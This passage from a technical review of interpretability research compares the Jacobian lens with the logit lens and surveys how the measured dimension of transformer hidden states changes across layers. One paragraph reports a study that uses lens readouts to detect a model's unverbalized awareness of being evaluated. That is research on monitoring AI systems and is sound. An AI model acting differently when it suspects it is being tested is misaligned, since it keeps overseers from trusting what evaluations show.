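Nanda also questions why the lens works better than the logit lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues present it as a correction for changes in coordinates between layers. They also tested a version that makes the same correction but counts effects only at the current position. By Nanda's reading of their results, this version only mildly outperformed the logit lens, and most of the full lens's lead came from including later positions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report that even the restricted version looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their scores might hide this advantage,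 because an intermediate word counts as found if it appears at *any* layer, including late ones where the logit lens works well.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and found that its readout consists mainly of a few concepts expected soon in the text. This fits Nanda's view that later positions matter, but suggests that the useful ones are nearby.

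In other hands the lead over the logit lens has sometimes been small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two on Minerva-7B by counting prompts in which a lens reveals something the model leaves unsaid:

| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

In the earliest band of layers, six prompts worked only with the Jacobian lens and four only with the logit lens, a difference that looks like noise. Between 61% and 94% depth, the Jacobian lens worked on every prompt that the logit lens did, plus four more. This advantage is more consistent, but four prompts is a small number.

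The choice of words to look for can matter more than the choice of lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether Jacobian lens readouts predict when a model will produce a marker of evaluation awareness (recognising that a text is a test). It measures this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Anthropic's scoring method gave a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks. A longer list of relevant words raised the median to 0.717, but one benchmark stayed near chance.

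*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The writer is a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code, but confirmed that setting $J_l=I$ reproduced the logit lens exactly and that the derivatives matched direct measurements.

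The main test, however, measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens does badly at this, so the result doesn't contradict them. The Jacobian lens also lost on a second test, which scored the tokens up to five places further on and is more relevant because the lens is meant to capture later effects. But neither test measured whether the lenses reveal unstated intermediate steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

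The experiment also showed that measuring lenses by rank can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ made the Jacobian lens score better than its rival at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them commas, spaces and similar filler. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by ranking them highly regardless of the hidden state.

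### Steering without a readable answer

A state can also influence the output through directions that a lens doesn't decode. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task. To get one for finding antonyms, you take the average state at the last token of prompts that contain worked examples, and subtract the average for prompts without examples:

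$$v=\mathbb{E}[x^l_{\text{examples}}]-\mathbb{E}[x^l_{\text{no examples}}]$$

You then add a multiple of v to the state for a new prompt without examples. If the model now gives the right antonym, the steering has worked.

Nadaf ran 12 tasks on six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each of the 72 combinations, Nadaf measured how often steering produced the right answer, and how often the answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens at its best layer in the *unsteered* run. A rate above 10% counted as success. The lens succeeded and steering failed in only 3 combinations, all in Mistral models, though Nadaf had expected to find this pattern. In 10 combinations, steering succeeded although the lens failed at every layer.

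The vectors themselves also decoded to an incoherent mix of tokens, even those that steered with over 90% accuracy, so they seem to encode a task rather than specific output tokens. They worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. Early states can thus determine an output before later layers put it into a form the unembedding can decode.

It is less clear whether the unsteered state already contained the answer. Nadaf trained a small nonlinear network to find it there, and the network succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases. In those cases, the information was present in a form the logit lens can't read. In the other five, the model may not have computed the answer until the vector was applied.

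Nadaf also tried a tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 gaps between steering and decoding. But this version could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, not rotate or mix them, so the result is little evidence of what a full tuned lens or a Jacobian lens would find. The steering and decoding success rates also aren't fully comparable, because for most tasks steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to show the correct token at a single position.

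### What does a readable token show?

When a token ranks high in the logit lens, the state points towards that token's unembedding row more than towards most others. In the tuned lens, a high rank means that states like this one tend to come before that output. In the Jacobian lens, it means that moving the state further in its current direction would raise the token's score now or later, on average over many texts.

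Reading tokens from an earlier layer, like using a linear probe, doesn't establish that the model uses that information when it processes the current text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this caution for both the logit lens and the tuned lens in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. It also applies to the Jacobian lens, because the causal effects it is built from are averages over other texts.

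To test whether the model uses the Jacobian lens's directions, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take the directions for two tokens, such as "spider" and "ant", and measure how much of each the state contains. They then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. The model must have been using something along the "spider" direction to reach its original answer.

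Such swaps often fail. *J-Space* reports a wider test that replaced one concept with another across several kinds of question. The expected new answer appeared in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. A failed swap is hard to interpret because the direction may capture only part of the concept, or the model may also hold the information elsewhere.

A hidden state can contain a concept that a lens doesn't show. All three lenses represent concepts only as single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to write. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which may appear in a readout only as "photo", making it indistinguishable from other words that start with "photo". A concept can also lie in the effective null space, which barely affects the logit lens's output.

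A readable token is also not enough to tell what the state represents. If "Paris" ranks first in the readout near the end of the model, the state may represent the city, the word the model is about to produce, or both. All three lenses label a direction by the token it favours, so they give the same label in each case.

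## How many dimensions do the states use at each layer?

At any one layer, the states that a model produces for many texts form a cloud of points in d-dimensional space. Researchers have measured the dimension of this cloud layer by layer. Some find a peak in the middle of the network, while others find a low point there. These results conflict partly because "dimension" refers to several quantities, which can differ by a factor of a thousand.

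### Counting linear directions

Three common measures start from the covariance matrix of the states. Let $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ be its eigenvalues, largest first, and let $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ be the share of the variance along the i-th eigenvector, also known as a principal component. The simplest measure is the number of principal components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. The other two measures don't need a cutoff:

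$$\text{participation ratio}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

If the variance is spread equally over 50 directions, the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 50, and 45 components hold 90% of the variance. When the shares are unequal, the measures diverge. Suppose d is 4,096, one direction holds half the variance, and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 4, because squaring the shares makes the small ones negligible. The effective rank is about 128, and 3,277 components are needed to hold 90% of the variance.

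### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where a state lies among its close neighbours. Researchers estimate it from the distances between states, without using a covariance matrix.

The TwoNN estimator takes each state's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$, and computes the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$. Suppose the states are evenly spread at this small scale, with intrinsic dimension m. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as the m-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour is closer than $r_2/t$ is $t^{-m}$. In other words,

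$$P(\mu>t)=t^{-m}$$

On a line, half the ratios are above 2. In ten dimensions, half are above 1.07, because the two nearest neighbours are usually almost equally far away. The most likely value of m, given N ratios, is

$$\hat m=\frac{N}{\sum_i\log\mu_i}$$

For example, the ratios 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20 give an estimate of 9.2.

At such short distances, random noise can make the dimension look too high. Other estimators therefore use more neighbours. One compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distances to all closer ones:

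$$\hat m=\frac{1}{\text{mean of }\log(r_k/r_j)}$$

The mean runs over all states and over every j from 1 to k − 1. With k = 2, this is the earlier formula. Another estimator, GRIDE, uses the ratio of the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours. A large k introduces other errors, since the cloud may curve or change density over longer distances. Researchers usually try several values of k and choose one from a range where the estimate hardly changes.

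### Why the measures can disagree

A path can run one unit out along an axis and back to the start, then do the same along each of 999 other axes. Away from the start, a single number describes a position on the path, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. But the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole path has 1,000 dimensions.

A second path takes one step along each of the 1,000 axes without ever going back. It also has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and spans 1,000 linear dimensions, but most of its variance lies along a few long diagonals. The table compares evenly spaced points on both paths with a cloud that has the unequal variances described above:

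| Set of points | Intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path that returns to the start | 1 | 999 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Path that never turns back | 1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 6 |
| Cloud with one dominant direction | 4,096 | 4 | 128 | 3,277 |

A low intrinsic dimension is therefore no evidence that the states lie in a small linear subspace. Carlini and colleagues recovered the full widths of ada and babbage, but the final states of these models could still have had an intrinsic dimension of 20.

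### Profiles with a peak

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured these profiles mainly in models of proteins and images. They averaged the states over all positions to get one vector per protein or image, then applied TwoNN to the vectors for 25,299 proteins and 90,000 images.

The ESM-2 protein models learn to fill in missing amino acids. The intrinsic dimension of their hidden states peaked in the first third of the layers, at about 20 in the model with 35 million parameters, 25 in the one with 650 million, and 32 in the one with 3 billion. It then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the layers. At the end it rose again, almost to its value at the input.

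Image GPT, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, had early peaks of similar height. In its two larger versions, the dimension fell only to about 22, roughly 40% of the way through the layers, then rose to a smaller second peak and fell again near the output. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the final rise in ESM-2 to its training task, in which the last layers have to recover missing tokens from their context.

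*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), reports a similar early peak in language models. It covers five models released between 2022 and 2024: OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. All have 32 layers and d = 4,096. The texts were 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, in sets of 10,000. The researchers took the state at the last token, the only one with access to the whole passage, and estimated the dimension with GRIDE, usually with k around 32.

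The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most, far below the states' 4,096 dimensions. In four of the five models, the main peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak towards the final layers, which was lower than the main peak except in OLMo, where the two were equally high.

Two controls link the main peak to language processing. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each corpus, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low at every layer. The peak was also absent in untrained models and grew during Pythia's training.

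Training raised the dimension at every layer of Pythia. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, however, the early peak formed first, and then the dimension of the layers after it dropped, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better. The rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and the model's loss was 0.65, but it was based on only 15 combinations of five models and three corpora, and the three results for each model aren't independent. The correlation between the peak's height and the loss was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance.

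### Writes and states in multiple-choice questions

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, by Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), covers 28 open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Gemma, Phi and Pythia. In the main experiments, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. At the last token of each prompt, the researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of each MLP's output and, separately, of the hidden state after that output is added.

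The dimension of the MLP writes rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. The dimension of the states changed more smoothly, with a less pronounced peak. The paper's summary describes later layers as compressing the representation again, but the clearest evidence for this is in the MLP writes.

The states at a layer can vary along many directions even if the layer's writes vary along only a few, because the state also contains everything the earlier layers wrote. For example, if the last MLPs only raised or lowered the scores of four answer letters, their writes might vary along three or four directions, but the states could still vary along many more.

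The profile's shape also depended on the task. The profile peaked sharply on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and was flatter on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the dimension of the last MLP's writes.

Joshi and colleagues also tracked the states of Pythia models while the models learned arithmetic. Over training, the number of dimensions the states used came to peak in the middle layers and fall towards the output.

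Joshi and colleagues compared these profiles with the logit lens's accuracy at each layer. In the multiple-choice tests, accuracy often jumped just after the dimension peaked. In the larger Pythia models doing arithmetic, it began to rise just after the dimension reached a low point. So neither a peak nor a low point is a general sign that a model has reached its answer, and they treat the link as a correlation. They also found that the dimension at the last layer was only weakly related to a model's accuracy, and that this relation disappeared when they counted only models that beat the baseline.

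### Profiles with a low point in the middle

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that the intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers, and they link this fall to abstract rules. Their main model is Qwen3-8B.

To test for such rules, they built sequences that follow the same pattern with different words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. They trained linear probes on sequences from one vocabulary to identify the pattern from a layer's total write, then tested the probes on sequences from the other. The probes worked best in the middle layers, where it was harder to identify the specific word. This is good evidence that the middle layers write information about the pattern itself.

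The dimension estimates come from different data, though. Zhang and colleagues collected the states from a model's answers to 50 maths word problems, using up to 30 generated tokens per answer, or at most 1,500 states. The study therefore doesn't show that the dimension falls while a model works out a rule.

The sampling may also affect the estimate. The estimator compared each state with its 20 nearest neighbours, and up to 29 other states came from the same answer as that state. If states from one answer lie close together, the estimate partly reflects how states change within an answer rather than how they differ between texts.

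Zhang and colleagues report the same overall pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, but Cheng and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. The two models have the same basic architecture, so a difference between model families is unlikely to explain the opposite profiles. Differences in the texts and in how the researchers sampled the states are more plausible explanations.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) also reports a low point in the middle layers, using yet another measure. It computes the effective rank of the states at all token positions in one prompt, which describes how much the states differ from position to position. With T tokens, the result can't exceed T − 1, however wide the model is.

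Eliasof tested 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families on 12 benchmarks, most with 120 prompts per model. In every model, the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose towards the output. As the rank fell, the leading direction's share of the variance grew. The main profiles cover only five evenly spaced depths from the first layer to the last, so they locate the minimum only roughly. Some follow-up tests included measurements at every layer, which also showed a minimum.

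Matrix entropy, another linear measure, follows a similar pattern across layers. Researchers usually define it as the logarithm of an effective rank. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, entropy was high at the first layer, dropped sharply and then rose to a peak around layer 27 of 32. In Qwen3-4B Instruct, it also started high, fell and rose again, peaking at layer 28 of 36. Joshi and colleagues mention *Layer by Layer* (2025) as an earlier attempt to link entropy to how models make decisions.

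Most profiles of newer models come from versions with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Valeriani and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a larger model, Llama 2 70B from 2023, using sentences from film reviews. Its profile had three peaks and two low points, so the simpler shapes may not hold for much larger models.

### Are the last layers low-dimensional?

Compared with the width of the residual stream, the intrinsic dimension is low at *every* layer, not only the last ones. Estimates in the study by Joshi and colleagues mostly lay between 5 and 37, for models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. A claim that late layers are special needs a fall relative to the layers before them, and only some of the studies find one:

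| Study | What was measured | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues, ESM-2 | Average state per protein | Rise |
| Valeriani and colleagues, larger Image GPT models | Average state per image | Fall after a second peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | State at the last token | Second peak near the end, usually below the main one |
| Joshi and colleagues, multiple choice | MLP writes at the last token | Fall |
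| Joshi and colleagues, Pythia on arithmetic | State at the last token | Fall |
| Zhang and colleagues | States for generated tokens | Low point is in the middle |
| Eliasof | States across one prompt | Rise |
| *Surfing the Activation Wave* | Matrix entropy | Peak at 78–84% of depth |

In language models, the number of dimensions falls most clearly in the late layers on tasks with short, constrained answers (a letter or the result of a sum). Cheng and colleagues found that on ordinary text, late states in most models had fewer dimensions than states at the main peak. However, the decline wasn't steady, and OLMo's second peak was as high as its first.

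Eliasof's results don't directly contradict those from the last token, because late-layer states could differ more between positions within one prompt while the states at the last token differ less between prompts.

### Where is the semantic content?

Cheng and colleagues link meaning to the layers where dimension peaks, while Valeriani and colleagues find it best expressed near the low point after a peak.

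The main evidence for the peak comes from trained classifiers. Cheng and colleagues used the states at each layer to detect swapped words, randomly replaced nouns or verbs, and clauses in the wrong order. Accuracy was generally at or near its highest within the peak. Accuracy at classifying sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there. Classifiers for surface form, however, became worse at identifying how long a sentence was, and as the dimension rose they also became worse at identifying which words it contained.

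Valeriani and colleagues instead measured the share of a state's nearest neighbours that had the same label. For proteins, they used the superfamily, a group with a distant common ancestor, as the label and ignored close relatives. This share rose through the peak and reached about 0.8 on the low plateau after it. In the largest Image GPT model, the share of neighbours showing the same kind of object reached its maximum of 0.35 near the low point.

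The different kinds of data can't explain the whole conflict. When Valeriani and colleagues applied their method to Llama 2 70B, neighbouring sentences most often shared the same sentiment at the first low point, about 30% of the way through the layers. That relative depth falls inside the peak that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. The two studies therefore place semantic content at similar depths in Llama models, but one finds a low point there and the other a peak. The Llama 2 result comes from one model and one dataset, so it shows only that a language model *can* fit the low-point account.

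Pooling probably matters more. Averaging over 100 positions shrinks components that vary independently between tokens to about a tenth of their length, while components shared by the whole text, such as those for its topic, keep their full length. The state at the last token also contains information about that token and what might follow it. Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging lowered the dimension without changing the shape of the profile, but they tested this on a convolutional image network, so it is weak evidence about how an average differs from the last token in a language model.

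The choice of test may matter too, and Cheng and colleagues name both pooling and the nearest-neighbour test as possible reasons for the conflict. Suppose one coordinate of a state is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and m other coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance between two states is then 2m if their labels match and 2m + 4 if they don't:

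| Other coordinates (m) | Same label | Different labels | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,004 | 89 |

With 1,000 other coordinates, the label has almost no influence on which states are neighbours. A trained classifier can recover the label perfectly in both cases, because it only needs the one coordinate. A nearest-neighbour test therefore tends to give higher scores to layers where little else varies.

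This makes the two findings compatible. Semantic information could become available during the peak and then dominate the distances between states once other variation has shrunk. The accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' classifiers generally stayed high after the peak, which fits this explanation. But neither study applied both tests to the same states of the same language model, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

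In the last layer of ESM-2, the share of neighbours from the same superfamily dropped from about 0.8 to 0.4. The layer may have lost information about superfamilies, or it may have kept that information while differences related to predicting amino acids had more influence on the distances that determine neighbours.

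## Why can late states look low-dimensional?

Measured dimension can fall for reasons that have little to do with what the states represent. A few huge values can dominate the variance, all states can share one direction, texts with the same next token can cluster, or the prompts can be too similar. Each cause affects some measures more than others. One of the best-documented causes, a huge state at the first token, lowers measured dimension mainly in the middle layers rather than the late ones.

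### Coordinates with huge variance

If the covariance matrix of a cloud of states has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, its participation ratio is only 4.0, although the states vary along 1,000 directions. Removing the one large direction raises the ratio to 999. Increasing the large eigenvalue to 10,000 instead lowers the ratio to 1.2, even though the variance along the other 999 directions is unchanged.

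Trained models have directions like this, which often coincide with single coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied the 12-layer versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which all have 768 dimensions. They took random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split each pair's cosine similarity into one term per coordinate. In the later layers, one to five coordinates dominated the total. In the final layer of XLNet, one of these "rogue dimensions" had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

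The rogue dimensions also determined which tokens looked similar. When the researchers removed three coordinates from GPT-2's final layer and recomputed the similarities from the other 765, the new values explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. The same procedure in the embedding layer gave 99.6%.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the model's predictions depend on these coordinates by setting one at a time to zero and measuring the KL divergence from the original prediction. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing a rogue dimension barely changed the prediction. The mismatch between a coordinate's variance and its effect on the prediction was smaller in BERT. They zeroed each coordinate by setting its gain and bias in a LayerNorm to zero, which happens after the division by the norm's scale. The coordinate still counted towards that scale, so the test would miss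 any effect it has on the model's confidence through the scale.

Rogue dimensions can also hide how much word meaning the late layers retain. Earlier work had found that similarities between words in the last layers hardly matched human ratings. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised every coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The apparent loss of meaning in these models' late layers therefore came largely from the way similarity was measured, though the models were small ones from 2018 and 2019 and the ratings covered only the meanings of single words.

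### Massive activations

Some huge values occur only at a few positions in a text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry of a state that is larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is around 2,500, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations occur in only two of this model's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Ten other coordinates have moderately large values at many tokens.

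A rare value can dominate the variance if it is large enough. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently with a variance of 0.25, for a total of 1,024. Now let one state in 1,000, the first token's, have a value of 2,500 in one coordinate. This adds about 2,500² × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 6,244 to the variance, and the participation ratio falls from 4,096 to 1.4. That coordinate now accounts for most of the variance, but it only separates first tokens from all others.

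The values contain very little information about the text, but the model needs them as constants. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 68.94%, compared with 68.95% originally. Setting them to zero reduced it to 36.75%.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one very long state makes the states of a text look low-dimensional. They stack the states into a matrix without subtracting the mean. Its largest squared singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the largest sum of squared projections that any single direction can achieve. Take the direction of the first state. That state contributes its full squared length M. The others have a total squared length R, and a share α of it lies along the same direction. Therefore

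$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,\qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R}\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

If the first state is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others, one direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total squared length, even when α is zero. If it is only ten times as long, that minimum drops to about 9%.

They also tested the cause directly in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP writes at the first token. The first token's state then stayed no more than twice as long as the others, and the entropy of the singular values remained at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks also disappeared.

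However, massive activations explain low dimension in the middle layers. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the compressed phase between roughly 20% and 85% of the depth. After that, the ordinary states grow until the first state is less than ten times as long as they are, and the measured dimension rises again. This pattern could explain why Eliasof, measuring all positions of a prompt together, found a minimum inside the network and a rise towards the output. Unless the prompt ends in a token that has massive activations of its own, they can't easily explain a late fall in dimension in studies that use only the last token, because those studies leave out the first position. In Mixtral 8x7B, such tokens include punctuation and words such as "and" and "of".

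Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP controls the large values, and that the coordinate's position is fixed for each model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's state suddenly grows at one layer and becomes nearly the same for every input. After that layer, a sample of only first-token states would therefore be low-dimensional, whatever the texts were about.

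### A direction shared by all states

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the average cosine similarity between the states of randomly chosen words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in layer 12. States that favour some directions in this way are called anisotropic, and Ethayarajh described them as occupying a narrow cone.

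A narrow cone can still have many dimensions. Suppose every state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 3, which points in a random direction within 1,000 other dimensions. Two states then have a cosine similarity of about 100/109 = 0.92. The participation ratio of the raw states is 1.2, but it rises to 1,000 once you subtract the mean.

The usual participation ratio is computed from the covariance matrix, which already has the mean subtracted, so a constant vector shared by all states doesn't affect it. Such a vector does affect measures based on raw states, including the entropy that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used. Subtracting the mean made similarities more informative in most of the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance.

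Ethayarajh also found signs that late states vary a lot within the cone. States for the same word in different sentences became less alike in higher layers, after adjusting for the similarity of random words. On average, one principal component explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's states. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated these analyses without the rogue dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to their removal, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) also reports much more anisotropy in GPT-2 and XLNet than in BERT and ELECTRA.

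Token frequency may explain part of the shared direction. A vector m that is present in every normalised state adds $w_v\cdot m$ to token v's logit after every text, so it can keep common tokens ahead of rare ones. Training also pushes the unembedding rows towards this arrangement. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's row is

$$(p_v-y_v)\,\bar{x}$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise. For a rare token, $y_v$ is almost always 0, so nearly every step moves its row slightly away from the current state. If the states share the direction m, the rows of rare tokens drift towards −m together.

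The strength of this shared component can change from text to text, for example because the model relies more on token frequencies when its predictions are uncertain. The component then has high variance, which centring can't remove. But frequency is probably not the whole explanation. Timkey and van Schijndel found rogue dimensions that respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. They cite the link to frequency from other work without testing it.

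### Texts with the same next token

The training loss depends on the final state only through the token probabilities it produces. If two texts get the same probabilities, their logits can differ only by a constant added to every token. Their normalised final states must then be identical, unless the unembedding maps some direction to zero or to an equal shift for all tokens. Training therefore tends to bring together the final states of texts that call for the same prediction, even if the texts have little else in common.

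In image classifiers, researchers have seen an extreme form of this called neural collapse. The final states for each class shrink to a single point, and these points spread out evenly. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for the same pattern in small language models, treating each of 29,233 possible next tokens as a class. They trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. For each token, they collected the final states of all the texts it followed.

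As model width and training time increased, the spread within each class fell relative to the distance between class means, and the directions of those means became more evenly spaced. The collapse was only partial. Over half the stories begin "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma. The model must produce the same state after that opening whichever token comes next, so the state belongs to more than one class.

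Part of the measured fall may come from longer states rather than tighter clusters. Wu and Papyan divided the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means. If every state doubled in length, this measure would fall to a quarter even though the clusters kept the same shape. The class means did get longer in wider models.

Hidden states can form clusters that each vary along only a few directions but together span many dimensions. Suppose 1,000 next tokens are equally common, and each has a cluster centred on its own axis, ten units from the origin. Within each cluster, the states vary slightly along only three directions. A state's nearest neighbours then belong to its own cluster, so a neighbour-based estimate of intrinsic dimension is about 3. But after subtracting their mean, the 1,000 centres vary equally along 999 directions, so the participation ratio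 for all the states is about 999.

Clustering by next token therefore mainly lowers neighbour-based estimates of dimension, while a rogue dimension mainly lowers counts of linear directions. The neighbour-based estimates also depend on the sample. If most next tokens appear only once in it, a state's nearest neighbours come from other clusters, and the estimate reflects how the cluster centres are arranged.

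### Prompts that are too alike

If we keep only the texts in this example whose next token is A, B, C or D, the four remaining centres span three dimensions, so the participation ratio drops from 999 to about 3. The model hasn't changed, and the other 996 clusters still exist, but the sample no longer includes texts from them. Multiple-choice tests restrict the answers in this way, and Joshi and colleagues found one of the clearest late declines on such tests.

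A shared template narrows the sample further. If every prompt has the form "The capital of … is", the last token, the grammar and the kind of answer required are always the same. A direction that separates past from present tense would show no variance in this sample, even if the model represents tense clearly.

Similar prompts can lower the dimension more in late layers than in middle ones. Halfway through the model, the state at the last token may still contain details of the question, such as names and numbers. Near the output, those details may affect the state less than the choice between the four answer letters does. The drop in dimension would then be real for these prompts but not a general property of the layer.

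The number of prompts also limits the participation ratio, just as the number of tokens limits Eliasof's measure. A sample of 1,000 states from a cloud with equal variance along 4,096 directions has a participation ratio of only about 800. This limit can't explain a ratio of 10 from 1,000 states, but it matters for experiments with a few dozen prompts.

### The measure depends on the coordinates

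A model's token scores don't determine the participation ratio of its states. Leaving the final norm aside, take any invertible d by d matrix A. Replace every final state h by Ah, and replace $W_U$ by $W_UA^{-1}$. Then

$$(W_UA^{-1})(Ah)=W_Uh$$

and every logit stays the same. The covariance matrix of the states changes from Σ to $A\Sigma A^\top$, however, and its eigenvalues can change with it. In the cloud with one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 of 1, let A stretch or shrink only the large direction:

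| Stretch | Largest eigenvalue | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 100,000 | 1.02 |
| × 1 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| × 0.1 | 10 | 926 |

Choosing $A=\Sigma^{-1/2}$ makes every eigenvalue equal, which makes the participation ratio $d$. A rotation leaves the ratio unchanged. No invertible $A$ can change the number of directions with nonzero variance or the true intrinsic dimension. Estimates of intrinsic dimension from a limited sample can change, though, because stretching the cloud of states affects which ones are neighbours.

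The norm in a real model limits this freedom. Stretching a state before an RMSNorm changes the number the norm divides by, so some choices of A now change the logits. But you can still apply any A to the normalised state just before the unembedding.

The same problem affects the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that features correspond to directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as equivalent. Rotating the hidden states preserves their participation ratio, but other invertible linear changes can alter it, even when the unembedding changes to match and the token scores stay the same.

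### Choosing coordinates by their effect on the output

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use this freedom to choose better coordinates. They start from concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They then look for an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that makes the directions for such concepts perpendicular.

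They also assume that if you pick a random word from the vocabulary, knowing its language tells you little about its gender. Their choice for two directions u and v in the space of unembedding rows is then

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top C^{-1}v$$

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows.

The matching change for states is $A=C^{1/2}$. If two states differ by δ, their squared distance in the new coordinates is

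$$\lVert C^{1/2}\delta\rVert^2=\delta^\top C\,\delta=\mathrm{Var}_v(w_v\cdot\delta)$$

This distance between two states is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between their logits. Two states are far apart only if the unembedding gives them different token scores. Rogue dimensions that barely affect the logits therefore contribute little to the distance, as does anything in the unembedding's effective null space. A participation ratio computed in these coordinates weights directions by how much they change the scores.

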